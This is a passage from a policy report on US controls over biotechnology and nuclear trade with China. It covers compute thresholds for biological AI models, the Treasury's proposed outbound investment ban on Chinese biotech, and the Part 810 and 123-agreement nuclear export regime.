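The rule does much less to slow a rival's research. A hundred genomes would add little to an AI model's training data, and Chinese companies can collect data from a population of 1.4 billion. American data would still help with some questions because it includes people of many different ancestries, but the rule does not recover data that sellers have already sent. Much of the biological data that scientists use for AI also does not concern identifiable people. It includes the genomes of bacteria and plants and the structures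 of proteins, which anyone can download from public databases.

Britain has taken a softer approach to its own genomic data: it has published guidance for major holders and will review whether to make the guidance legally binding. The Star reports that ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities with large genome datasets.

### AI models trained on biological sequences

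Biological AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and researchers use them to predict what a protein does or to design a new one. They are usually far smaller than chatbots. Biden's 2023 AI order therefore required developers to report models to the government if training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The outbound investment rule later set its threshold for a ban at 10^24 operations for biological models, a tenth of its general threshold.

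Both limits covered some well-known civilian research. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. Its training took an estimated 2.2 × 10^24 operations, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per unit of data. AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model behind a 2024 Nobel Prize, took about 3 × 10^21, roughly a thirtieth of the lower limit.

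Chip controls barely restrict models of this size. A data centre with 760 Nvidia H200 chips, just under the threshold in the November 2026 rule, could perform 10^23 operations in less than four days and 10^24 in about 38 days, assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. To limit biological models through hardware, a government would have to control much smaller clusters, including many that universities use for ordinary science.

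Training compute is also a poor measure of biological danger. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Including them would have barely changed the compute but might have greatly increased the risk. The lower thresholds would not have applied to a general chatbot with extensive knowledge of biology, because biological sequences make up only a small part of its training data.

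The 10^23 threshold ended with Biden's order, and no new number has replaced it. The Treasury's proposed ban on investing in Chinese AI developers of any size would also remove the 10^24 limit in the outbound rule. In June 2026 President Trump asked AI companies to give the government voluntary access to their models. A White House policy on high-risk life-science research followed in July and calls for monitoring dangers from AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy makes researchers, institutions and funders responsible for assessing and reporting on risky work.

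Duties on researchers and funders fit the problem better than a compute limit does, because officials can ask what a model is for and what data it was trained on. But these duties do not cover private companies that take no public money, and nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, as Arc did with Evo 2.

### How these control points compare with chips

Each biological control point has some of the four properties that Sastry and colleagues found in compute, but none combines them with a large effect on a rival's progress.

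| Control point | Purpose it suits best | Ease of definition | Alternatives for a Chinese buyer | Control after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Slowing a rival | High | Partial substitutes | Weak |
| Pathogens and toxins | Non-proliferation | High | Nature and domestic laboratories | None |
| Production equipment | Non-proliferation | Medium | Makers in China and elsewhere | Weak |
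| Cytometers and mass spectrometers | Slowing a rival, in theory | High for detector counts, lower for "specially designed" | Chinese cytometers, spectrometers from other countries | Weak |
| Synthetic DNA | Non-proliferation | High for known sequences, lower for new ones | Domestic suppliers | None for DNA, potentially strong for printers |
| Human genomic data | Protecting the people in the records | High | Data on other populations | None |
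| Biological AI models | Non-proliferation | High for compute, low for danger | Published models | None |

In one respect, a DNA printer could be easier to control than a chip that has already left the country. Under the new US policy, a printer must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, though it can work offline under certain conditions. The manufacturer builds this control into the machine, so the control keeps working after the sale. The policy applies only to buyers with federal funding, but a law could extend the requirement to every printer sold in the country.

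Biology differs most from computing in its supply chain, which is less concentrated. DNA sequencing used to be a possible exception, because the American company Illumina dominated the market. But Chinese companies such as MGI now make sequencers too, and in March 2025 Beijing felt secure enough to ban imports of Illumina's machines for several months. Thermo Fisher, another American company, comes closer to ASML's position in lithography. It dominates the market for the most advanced cryo-electron microscopes, which scientists use to see the shapes of proteins, and builds its top models in the Netherlands. Withholding these microscopes would inconvenience Chinese laboratories, but biologists can often learn a protein's shape in other ways, including with AI, whereas the most advanced chips can't be made without a lithography machine.

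Recent biosecurity research mostly looks for layers of protection rather than a single item to withhold. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats biological data, AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate problems. It focuses mostly on what to do when prevention fails, such as detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and recovering from it. That emphasis makes sense if determined attackers can get around any single control.

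The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, was more concerned with competition from China. In April 2025 it warned that the United States had about three years to act before it risked falling behind for good. Yet it mainly recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years on American biotechnology, and it urged the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource. It also supported gene synthesis screening, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in a two-page briefing (ARI, 2026). If the commission was right that China was already close to overtaking the United States, American officials have less to withhold than they had with chips in 2022, and a control is more likely to reduce American companies' sales than to deprive Chinese companies of a capability.

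## A worked case: biotechnology in the US outbound investment rule

The biological controls already in force restrict things that leave the United States, such as toxins, laboratory instruments and genomic records. The Treasury's proposal of October 2026 would instead ban American investment in most private Chinese companies that use living cells to make medicines. American drug companies could still pay those companies for the rights to their drugs, and much of the dispute over the proposal is about whether it makes sense to allow these payments while banning investment.

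### How biotechnology reached the proposed list

In his February 2025 "America First Investment Policy," President Trump told officials to devise "new or expanded restrictions" on American investment in certain Chinese sectors, including biotechnology, according to Fierce Pharma's *As calls for COINS Act expansion grow*. But Congress left biotechnology off the sector list when it passed the COINS Act that December. Rhodium Group explains that officials had often given technical reasons for their reluctance to control the field, saying they did not know how to define a sensitive investment or where to find a chokepoint like those in semiconductors.

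On May 21, 2026, Representative John Moolenaar urged Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a letter to make biotechnology a "prohibited technology". Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the House Select Committee on China, which had pushed for the COINS Act. He cited about $136 billion in licensing deals between American drug companies and Chinese biotechnology companies in 2025, according to MassBio's *CEO Innovation Policy Update 05.28.26* (2026), a newsletter from the Massachusetts industry association. He asked the Treasury to scrutinize most closely the deals involving drug patents and other intellectual property, drug discovery platforms, the ability to run clinical trials, and know-how for manufacturing biologics, which are medicines made in living cells. A country needs all of these for a strong drug industry, and none is specific to weapons.

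Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, also introduced the Biotech Investment National Security Act in the House. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on August 6, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026). The bill would add biotechnology to the COINS Act and apply the Act to licensing deals as well as joint ventures and share purchases.

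The Treasury's October 22 proposal gave these legislators a ban but not the licensing provision. Liu (2026) wrote in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions* that drug companies' dealmakers could "breathe a measured sigh of relief".

### What the entry covers

The proposed entry has eight main parts, which WilmerHale and Rhodium Group describe in their analyses.

| Part of the entry | What a covered Chinese company does | Example |
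|---|---|---|
| Pathogens and toxins | Makes or alters an agent on a US control list, or a new one that can cause harm | Botulinum toxin |
| Energetic materials | Makes explosives, propellants, pyrotechnics or their ingredients | A propellant ingredient from engineered bacteria |
| Functional materials | Makes bio-derived products with new or improved properties | A coating that repairs itself |
| Pharmaceutical compounds | Makes almost any kind of medicine or vaccine, or its delivery system | A cancer antibody |
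| Biofuels | Makes fuel from biological feedstock | Ethanol from maize |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Makes implants, headsets or software that link a brain to a device | An implant that lets a paralysed person type |
| Biomanufacturing equipment | Makes machines, parts or software for biological production | A large fermenter |
| Research tools | Makes DNA sequencing technology, bioinformatics tools or laboratory automation | A gene sequencer |

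For every substance from pathogens to biofuels, the ban applies only if the company develops, engineers or uses a "biological system", or a component of one, to produce or change the substance. A biological system could be a vat of yeast or a culture of hamster cells.

The entry is clearest where it cites existing lists, which an investor can look up. For pathogens and toxins, it refers to the federal lists of dangerous human, animal and plant agents, the US Munitions List and the Commerce Department's export control list. For manufacturing equipment, it refers to export control entries for fermenters and similar machines.

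Other parts are much harder to apply. The entry covers "novel" agents that can cause death or disease in a living organism. Bacteria are living organisms, so on a literal reading this includes a new virus engineered to kill drug-resistant bacteria in a patient's lungs. The functional materials include biosensors, which could mean a detector for nerve gas or an improved version of the test strips diabetics use to measure blood sugar.

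The military case for restricting investment is clear for explosives and propellants. It is weak for biofuels, because armies use the same fuels as civilians and Chinese companies do not need American investors' help with fermentation.

Pharmaceutical compounds matter most commercially. The entry includes small molecules, the chemical compounds in most ordinary pills, but only when a company uses a biological system to make or change them. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Plan to Expand Investment Curbs to Biotech Raises Drug Development Concerns* (2026), the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reads this as covering all biologics and all drugs made by fermentation. A pill made entirely by chemical synthesis would then fall outside the ban. But chemists often use an enzyme for one step of a synthesis, and an enzyme is arguably a component of a biological system. An investor might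 therefore have to study a company's production methods to know whether buying its shares is legal.

The Treasury seems unsure where to draw these lines. It asked the public whether the pharmaceutical part should cover only advanced or frontier technologies, how to define a biological system, and whether the equipment categories need tighter boundaries, according to *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*, an article from Michigan's industry association, MichBio. The Treasury also acknowledged that the restrictions could damage national security if they harmed public health or American businesses.

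### The risks behind the entry

*Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* lists the Treasury's four stated risks: biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces, harm to supply chains, and Chinese self-sufficiency in military and surveillance technology. The rule's provisions on pathogens and fermenters address the weapons risk. Those on research tools fit the concern about self-sufficiency, since a Chinese laboratory with good domestic sequencers does not depend on American ones.

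Ordinary medicines are harder to connect to these risks. The closest fit is the supply chain, which is not among the capabilities in the COINS Act's "enable" test. An American shortage of antibiotics would be serious but would not in itself give the Chinese army a new capability. To justify the pharmaceutical part, the Treasury probably has to argue that the skills and equipment behind medicines also help to make weapons.

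Moolenaar made this argument in his comment on the proposal, writing that the platforms behind a cancer medicine are "the same capabilities that would enhance an adversary's bioweapons program" (quoted in Owens, 2026, *Pharma, biotechs push back on Trump's investment regulation*). His examples were antibody engineering, cell and gene therapy, and delivery systems. Some of this work does overlap with weapons research, because researchers who learn to use a virus to carry a gene into human cells also learn something about making viruses infect people. The overlap is less obvious for an antibody that attacks one kind of tumour. Even where the overlap exists, an investment ban helps only if American investors provide something that Chinese companies would otherwise lack.

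### The Pentagon's list and the BIOSECURE list

The proposal also draws on two lists of companies. In June 2026 the Pentagon added several prominent biotechnology companies to its 1260H list of Chinese military companies for the first time, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Listing does not stop private American companies from doing business with the listed companies, but it has made boards of directors warier of Chinese biotechnology deals in general.

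The other list comes from the BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed in the same defence bill as the COINS Act. It bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and restricts federal funding. The law firm Fox Rothschild explains that the bans will take effect only after officials amend the federal purchasing rules. Existing contracts with most listed companies can continue for five years, but companies already on the 1260H list get no such grace period and face the ban 60 days after the amendment.

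At the end of October 2026, Rhodium Group still described the BIOSECURE list as forthcoming. The White House budget office has until December 18, a year after the Act became law, to publish it. Being on the Pentagon's 1260H list does not automatically put a company on the BIOSECURE list as a biotechnology company of concern.

If a company is on either list, a deal with it that would otherwise be reportable is banned. Listing would at first change nothing for a company that only develops medicines, because the proposal already bans investment in it. It would matter for a company such as a sequencing group that also makes ordinary computer chips, because investment in those chips would otherwise be reportable.

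The Pentagon's and the budget office's lists of companies would matter far more if the Treasury moved ordinary medicines to the reporting tier. Americans could then invest in most Chinese drug companies after filing a notification, but not in those on the lists. This rule would be narrower, and investors could easily check whether a company was listed. But officials would have to keep the lists accurate, and companies would have more reason to challenge a listing in court.

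### One antibody, two deals

Suppose a Chinese biologist founds a company to develop an antibody against stomach cancer. Like many founders in China, she registers it in the Cayman Islands because foreign investors know the islands' company law. The laboratory and nearly all the staff are in Shanghai. An American venture fund agrees to pay $30 million for new shares that give it 10 per cent of the company.

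The fund's lawyers would probably go through the proposed rule in this order:

1. **Is this the kind of deal the rule covers?** Yes. The fund is American and is buying shares, and the rule sets no minimum percentage. The exception for publicly traded shares does not help because the company is private.
2. **Does the company count as Chinese?** Almost certainly. A Cayman registration would not decide the matter, because the proposal looks at where a company carries out its main business activities. Rhodium Group expects this change to bring in many Chinese biotechnology companies with Cayman registrations. The rule would also cover the company if a Chinese person could direct its management through shares, a contract or some other means. Pillsbury traces that test to the COINS Act, which added companies under Chinese "direction or control".
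3. **Does it do listed work?** Yes. Laboratories usually make antibodies by growing engineered hamster cells, so the company uses a biological system to produce a pharmaceutical compound.
4. **Which tier applies?** All the biotechnology in the proposal is in the prohibited tier, so the fund cannot buy the shares and then report the purchase.

If the fund went ahead anyway, it could face a fine of $60 million, twice the value of the deal. But the new rules are not retroactive. If the fund closed the deal before they took effect, only the current rule would apply, and it does not cover biotechnology.

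Now suppose an American drugmaker pays the company $100 million in cash for the right to develop and sell the same antibody outside China, and promises up to $900 million more if the drug does well. It buys no shares and sets up no joint venture, so the proposed ban would not apply. When the US Treasury first outlined the outbound programme in 2023, it did not expect to cover intellectual-property licences, and it has kept to that approach.

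The Shanghai laboratory could therefore take $100 million from the drugmaker but not $30 million from the fund. It could spend the money on more scientists, new fermenters or an unrelated project. The drugmaker's staff would probably discuss trial design and manufacturing with their Chinese counterparts, so the laboratory would gain some know-how too.

Small changes in the terms could change the result.

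| Deal for the antibody | Likely result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| American fund buys 10 per cent of the company | Banned |
| American drugmaker licenses the drug for cash | Allowed |
| American drugmaker licenses the drug and buys a few shares | Share purchase banned |
| The two companies share costs, assets and profits | Unclear, possibly a banned joint venture |
| The Chinese company moves the drug into a new foreign company that an American fund finances | At risk, depending on who directs the new company and where it works |
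| Swiss drugmaker buys the whole Chinese company | Allowed, but its American executives must stay out of the decision |

The law firm Arnold & Porter, whose analysis MichBio summarises, warns that a licence could fall under the ban if it comes with shares or a collaboration involving shared capital, assets or profits. Drug companies often share profits because neither side knows what an experimental drug is worth. China Economic Review's *US Treasury considers investment controls on Chinese biotech* (2026) also lists spinoffs, such as the new foreign company in the table, among the exposed deals.

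The rule treats the two deals differently because officials designed it for chips. According to the Brookings analysis, China had no advanced chips to sell, so American money could reach the developers of such chips only through investment. A rule on investment therefore covered most of the relevant money. But Chinese biotechnology companies do have something to sell, so American drugmakers can pay them without taking a stake.

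### The case for the ban

Supporters emphasise the help that investors give a company after investing. A venture fund that owns 10 per cent of a company wants all its drugs to succeed, including future ones. The fund may recruit an experienced medical director, explain what American regulators expect from a trial, and introduce the next investor. A drugmaker that licenses one antibody mainly wants that antibody to work. Owens reports that some experts fear American drug companies are sending China critical expertise as well as money.

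The best defence of a rule that bans share purchases but allows licensing is that Americans could buy Chinese discoveries without helping to build the companies that make them. Michael Faulkender and Adam Savit of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, took this position in their comment. They asked the Treasury to "keep the pharmaceutical definition broad and confirm that licensing is outside the rule". Both are former Trump administration officials, and Faulkender was deputy Treasury secretary in 2025.

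Moolenaar wants the Treasury to also cover licences and joint development deals that transfer money, intellectual property or know-how. His position is more consistent if the aim is to keep all American money out of Chinese biotechnology, but adopting it would hurt American patients and companies much more.

Supporters also worry about dependence, because the United States already relies on China for many older medicines. *Testimony to the Special Committee on Aging* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, puts American reliance on China for acetaminophen at 72 per cent. More than 600 medicines contain this common painkiller. The testimony also cites a Brookings estimate that at least a quarter of the drugs sold in the United States, by volume, involve active ingredients made in China.

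The same could happen with new drugs and research supplies. In *The Pharma Choke Point*, Bollyky, Yadav and colleagues (2026) note that three companies supply 86 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. One is Chinese, and the other two have a significant presence in China. If Chinese companies also came to own the best new cancer drugs, Beijing could threaten to withhold them in a dispute, much as it restricted rare-earth exports in 2025.

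The danger is plausible, but an investment ban would do little to reduce the existing dependence, because American venture funds did not create China's acetaminophen industry. Bollyky and colleagues instead recommend federal investment in new DNA synthesis technology, disclosure of where supplies come from, and joint purchasing with allies.

An American drugmaker that holds the rights to a new antibody drug and knows how to produce it could keep supplying patients if relations with China broke down, but not if it relied on a factory in Shanghai. Officials who want to reduce China's leverage should therefore care more about where a company makes a drug than about who owns shares in the laboratory that discovered it.

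### The case against it

"Drugs Are Not Semiconductors", a Brookings comment published on December 8, is the most detailed criticism. As EconoTimes summarises it, the comment accepts that the security concerns are valid but argues that the proposal misses the ways the risks spread. Finished drugs are not weapons components, and the security concern is with genetic information, know-how and production capacity. Companies can also transfer these through contract research, contract manufacturing, hiring and scientific collaboration, none of which the proposal covers.

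Brookings also argues that a ban could leave Chinese developers better off in the short run. If an American company cannot pay partly in shares or through a joint venture, it may offer more cash in a licensing deal. A Chinese developer can spend cash immediately, whereas the value of any shares it receives depends on how the drug performs.

The critics' other main concern is the effect on patients. China's share of the world's phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, rose from about 10 per cent in 2021 to about 40 per cent in 2025, according to Brookings. A drug can be harder to replace than an advanced chip, because a patient whose cancer responds to it may have no alternative. If American investors withdraw and nobody takes their place, a useful drug could arrive years late or never.

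Former officials have made similar arguments in the press, including Gerrish, who was deputy US trade representative in Trump's first term. *Trump can strengthen US biotech by getting restrictions right* (Gerrish, 2026) cites Merck's 2022 licence for sac-TMT, an experimental cancer drug from the Chinese company Kelun-Biotech, as a partnership that helps America. This example supports the critics only in part, because the proposal would still allow a plain licence. Merck also bought shares in Kelun-Biotech before the company listed in Hong Kong, and the proposal would ban such a purchase.

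Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator who chaired the subcommittee that oversees the National Institutes of Health, warns in *Trump's latest China crackdown puts American lives on the line* (2026) that Chinese companies would turn to America's competitors or learn to do without foreign partners. He also cites the United States' $3.7 billion pharmaceutical trade surplus with China in 2025 as evidence that China relies on American medicines. The surplus is weak evidence for this and does not show which country would run short first, because a few expensive patented drugs can outweigh huge quantities of cheap ingredients in the trade figures.

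Most of the companies and investors who commented on the proposal stood to lose deals. PhRMA, the largest American drug industry association, wanted the Treasury to leave medicines out or narrow the entry substantially. Jennifer Walton, a senior vice president at Pfizer, wrote that the rule would restrict ordinary drug development "without materially slowing the advancement of China's biotechnology sector". In a comment signed by dozens of investors, biotechnology executives and patient advocates, the advocacy group No Patient Left Behind asked the Treasury to separate dangerous activities from legitimate research.

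Some biotechnology companies support the administration's approach, but Owens found that the vast majority of those who spoke publicly thought it went too far. American start-ups may have a commercial interest in a ban, since they compete with Chinese companies for investors and licensing deals.

Some of the warnings concern a stricter policy than the one the Treasury proposed. *The paradox of biotech protectionism*, by the American biotechnology investment firm RA Capital, describes a hypothetical law that would ban licences as well as share purchases and stop American regulators from considering clinical trial data from China. Such a law would shut many Chinese drugs out of the United States. The Treasury's proposal does not regulate which medicines Americans can buy, and a Swiss company that bought the Shanghai laboratory could still seek approval to sell the antibody in the United States.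 However, Brookings notes that the proposal does not specify how officials should treat Chinese drugs that foreign companies bring to the American market.

### What $136 billion means

Moolenaar's figure of $136 billion is a headline value, which includes everything a buyer might eventually pay. Most of the money depends on the drug passing trials, winning approval and selling well, so the figure does not show how much American companies are actually sending to China.

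The invented antibody licence has a headline value of $1 billion. Suppose the drugmaker pays $100 million on signing and owes $50 million when the final stage of trials begins, $150 million on approval, and $700 million if annual sales reach certain levels. Early in a drug's development, the chances of reaching these points might be 20 per cent, 10 per cent and 2 per cent. The expected payment, in millions of dollars, is then:

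100 + (0.2 × 50) + (0.1 × 150) + (0.02 × 700) = 139

The company can expect about 14 per cent of the headline value, most of it on signing. Both sides may still want to announce a $1 billion deal, because a large number impresses shareholders. Royalties, a share of annual sales, usually come on top of the headline value, but they also depend on the drug reaching the market.

The Brookings figures are more useful for judging the ban. In 56 major deals announced since January 2025, foreign companies agreed to pay Chinese developers about $13.1 billion upfront. Disclosed equity investments came to about $0.7 billion. Dividing the $13.1 billion by Moolenaar's $136 billion total would be misleading, because the two figures cover different periods and sets of deals. Moolenaar's total may also include European buyers. CSIS's *The United States Cannot Afford Disarray as China Strengthens Its Biopharmaceutical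 Industry* puts all the drugs licensed from China to the West in 2024 at $48 billion, so $136 billion for American buyers alone a year later would be nearly three times as much.

Comparing upfront payments with equity is sounder. Together they came to $13.8 billion, and equity made up about 5 per cent of that. If the ban eliminated all the equity and nobody replaced the money, Chinese developers would still receive the other 95 per cent. If companies turned half of the equity into cash licences, the loss would fall to about 2.5 per cent. The ban would also not apply to some of the buyers and investors, because they are European or Japanese.

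These figures weaken the claim that the ban would leave Chinese biotechnology short of capital, but they do not rule out a larger effect on young companies. A start-up with no drug ready to license depends on investors, and its funding rounds may be too small or too private to appear among major deals. An experienced American fund might also give advice worth more than its money. The Treasury would need to know how much American venture funds invest in Chinese drug start-ups, which a notification requirement could show, and how easily other investors could replace them.

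The same figures weaken the critics' warnings about patients. If nearly all the money is already spent on licences, and the rule does not cover plain licences, most Chinese drugs should still reach the United States. The rule poses a greater danger to early-stage drugs, which may never be ready to license without investors, and to deals that combine a licence with shares or shared profits. If the Treasury extended the ban to licensing, it would restrict far more money, but American patients could lose access to many of the drugs that the money pays for.

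The Treasury asked for comments on public health risks, but according to Brookings, the department's cost analysis did not count deals that companies would restructure, delay or abandon. Those changes are the main ways an investment ban imposes costs, so an analysis that omits them mostly measures the cost of paperwork.

### What the Treasury could change

Victor Bultó, president of Novartis's US business, made one of the most practical suggestions. He would keep the ban on investments connected to controlled compounds, such as toxins, and make deals involving other medicines either reportable or exempt. Novartis has an interest in looser rules, but his proposal would still ban the deals most likely to help someone make a weapon.

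Brookings recommends narrowing "biological systems" to work in which a company builds real capabilities. It would also define a joint venture by what the partners do together, rather than by how one pays the other. The rule would then treat a profit-sharing deal and a cash licence alike if they involved the same exchange of know-how, but it could also ban some ordinary licences. Brookings also suggests that the Treasury finalise only the parts of the entry for which another agency has assessed the risk. The pathogens and fermenters on existing export control lists would easily meet that condition, while biofuels and most medicines probably would not.

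The Treasury could make any of these changes before its March 2027 deadline. Adding licences would be harder. Fierce Pharma reports that the COINS Act lets the Treasury cover other types of deal without new legislation, but companies had no clear warning that the final rule might ban a plain licence. The Treasury would therefore probably have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Congress could also pass the Biotech Investment National Security Act, which would bring licences under the COINS Act whatever the Treasury decides.

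## Nuclear energy: what is already controlled and what could be added

Neither the COINS Act nor the sector list the Treasury proposed in October 2026 covers nuclear energy, yet the United States already controls it far more tightly than biotechnology. An American engineer who advises a Chinese utility on a new reactor design usually needs the Energy Secretary's permission, even if the work involves no equipment or payment. Anyone who wants to add nuclear energy to either therefore has to show what this would add to the existing controls.

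Governments designed the older nuclear controls to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Since 2018, American officials have increasingly used these controls against China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964.

### Safeguards and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, works largely because inspectors can weigh and count uranium and plutonium. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Under rules called "safeguards", they also declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations with visits, seals and cameras. Most have also accepted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more sites, including some the government has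 not declared.

Safeguards can detect missing material, but they cannot stop a government from misusing a reactor it already has. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and keeps two lists.

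The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, keeps two lists. One covers nuclear material and equipment made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment machines. Except for the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries can generally import these from members only if they accept international safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Members made an exception for India in 2008. The other list covers dual-use items, such as certain machine tools. Members agreed on it in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for a secret nuclear weapons programme.

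Export control lists sometimes shrink. In August 2023 the Commerce Department amended five of its entries to match changes by the Nuclear Suppliers Group and removed one for columns used to make heavy water, according to BakerHostetler's *Nuclear-Related Export Controls Updated, Including for China* (2023).

The group decides by consensus, and China and Russia are members. It can agree on controls that make it harder for a new country to build a bomb, but China is very unlikely to accept one meant to hold back its own reactor industry. American officials who want the second kind of control have to impose it alone or persuade allies one at a time.

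### Agreements with partner countries

An American company cannot export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel unless the United States has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the buyer's government. These are called "123 agreements", after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes nine conditions for agreements with countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The partner must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities and promise not to use American exports for explosives or any other military purpose. It needs American consent before it transfers the exports to a third country. If it tests a bomb, the United States can demand the return of all the exports.

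The partner also needs consent before it enriches or reprocesses American material. Both processes can produce material for the core of a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel.

The United States has 26 peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements in force. They cover 50 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan, according to the Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*. China and Russia are among the 50 countries. The current agreement with China took effect in 2015 and lasts until October 2045.

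Congress has 90 days of "continuous session", which excludes long recesses, to review a new agreement. If the agreement meets all nine conditions, it can take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president has waived any condition, the agreement takes effect only if Congress votes for it. The COINS Act has no similar rule that varies the level of approval required, and the Treasury Secretary follows the same procedure whether adding a deadly toxin or a biofuel.

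The law does not require a partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates did so in its 2009 agreement, and supporters of strict terms call that promise the "gold standard". Saudi Arabia made no such promise in the agreement it signed in July 2026. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis by a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, the agreement could lead to enrichment inside the kingdom, depending on a two-year joint study of whether enrichment would make commercial sense. Saudi Arabia also does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. Instead, it accepts a bilateral arrangement that covers only facilities under the agreement.

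Congress had tried to discourage such terms with a 2019 law. It bars the president from sending lawmakers the required proliferation assessment for a country without an Additional Protocol until 90 days after submitting a report defending the agreement. Zengerle (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that on December 1 the sponsors of a Senate resolution to block the Saudi agreement expected a vote within days. AGSI still expected the agreement to take effect later that month.

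### One reactor sale and three licensing agencies

A 123 agreement permits trade but does not approve any particular export. Three agencies do that.

| Agency | Rules | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Part 810 | Reactor know-how, including designs, training and advice |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Part 110 | Reactors, their main components, and nuclear material |
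| Commerce Department | Export Administration Regulations | Dual-use goods and some ordinary power-plant equipment |

Before an American company can sell a small reactor to a utility in Thailand, the United States and Thailand need a 123 agreement. The current one took effect in July 2025, six months after the two governments signed it.

The company next has to share technical details so the utility can judge its bid. Under Part 810, it can do this without applying for permission if Thailand is a "generally authorised" destination, though it must report the activity. Otherwise it needs a "specific authorisation", which the Energy Secretary can grant only with the State Department's agreement and after consulting the NRC and the Commerce and Defense Departments. Thailand joined the generally authorised list on May 14, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally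 Authorized’ Destination List* (2026). The change spares the company a long wait, but it would still need a specific authorisation to share enrichment or reprocessing technology.

If the company wins the contract, it applies to the NRC for licences to ship the reactor and the fuel. The NRC checks for safeguards, physical security and a promise of peaceful use, among other conditions, and relies on the executive branch to judge whether the export would harm American security. The company also needs Commerce licences for items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, because Thailand is not a member of the group. The company can send an ordinary generator for the plant without a licence, but would need one if the buyer were in China.

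The Part 810 step has attracted the most complaints. *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports*, an article from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main American lobby group, reports that the average specific authorisation took 130 days in the 1990s and almost 400 days by the time of the study. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined 89 applications from 2008 to 2013 and identified where the delays occurred.

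| Stage | Target | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | 30 days | 71 days | 1,035 days |
| Review by other agencies | 30 days | 105 days | 810 days |
| Final review | None | 125 days | 921 days |

The three medians add up to about ten months, but this is only a rough guide to the typical total because an application that is slow in one stage may be quick in another. The average was nine months in both the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, according to Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2020* (2021). These figures are old, and processing times may have changed since. Commerce has a firmer deadline on paper, because a 1995 executive order gives it and the agencies it consults 90 days to settle an application or send it to the president.

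Much of the trade avoids the slow process of specific authorisation. In 2020, the Energy Department reviewed 568 reports on generally authorised activities but closed only 30 applications for specific authorisation. It approved 15, denied four and returned one without action, while companies withdrew the other ten. Since only half of the applications succeeded, the review probably stopped some transfers that a simple duty to notify would have allowed.

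President Trump tried to speed up exports in May 2025 by signing four executive orders on nuclear energy. One directed officials to seek at least 20 new 123 agreements by the end of the next Congress, in January 2029, and to decide on export applications faster. By September 2026, the only agreement that had come into force since the order was Thailand's, which the Biden administration had signed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Generic Schedules*, another of the orders directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. That order deals mainly with reactors inside the United States.

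### From weapons risk to rivalry with China

For years the United States accepted some military risk to sell reactors to China. Under a 2007 agreement, the American company Westinghouse transferred the technology for its AP1000, a large modern reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2015 government assessment warned that China could use the AP1000's unusual sealed pumps in naval reactors. The new 123 agreement, which governs nuclear cooperation between the two countries, still took effect that year.

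The policy changed in October 2018, when the Department of Energy (2018) announced measures to prevent the diversion of civil nuclear technology to military or other unauthorised uses. According to the Arms Control Association, Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, had argued that summer that China, through its policy of military-civil fusion, had in effect announced that it would use civilian nuclear technology for military purposes whenever it chose.

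The Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* sets out when officials should presume approval or refusal of a Part 810 application. They presume approval for extensions of transfers that began before 2018, help with operating reactors safely, and know-how needed to use a commercially available product. They presume refusal for small modular reactors, advanced designs not cooled by ordinary water, and most other new technology. They also presume refusal for China General Nuclear (CGN), a state-owned company that American prosecutors had charged with conspiring to obtain nuclear technology illegally.

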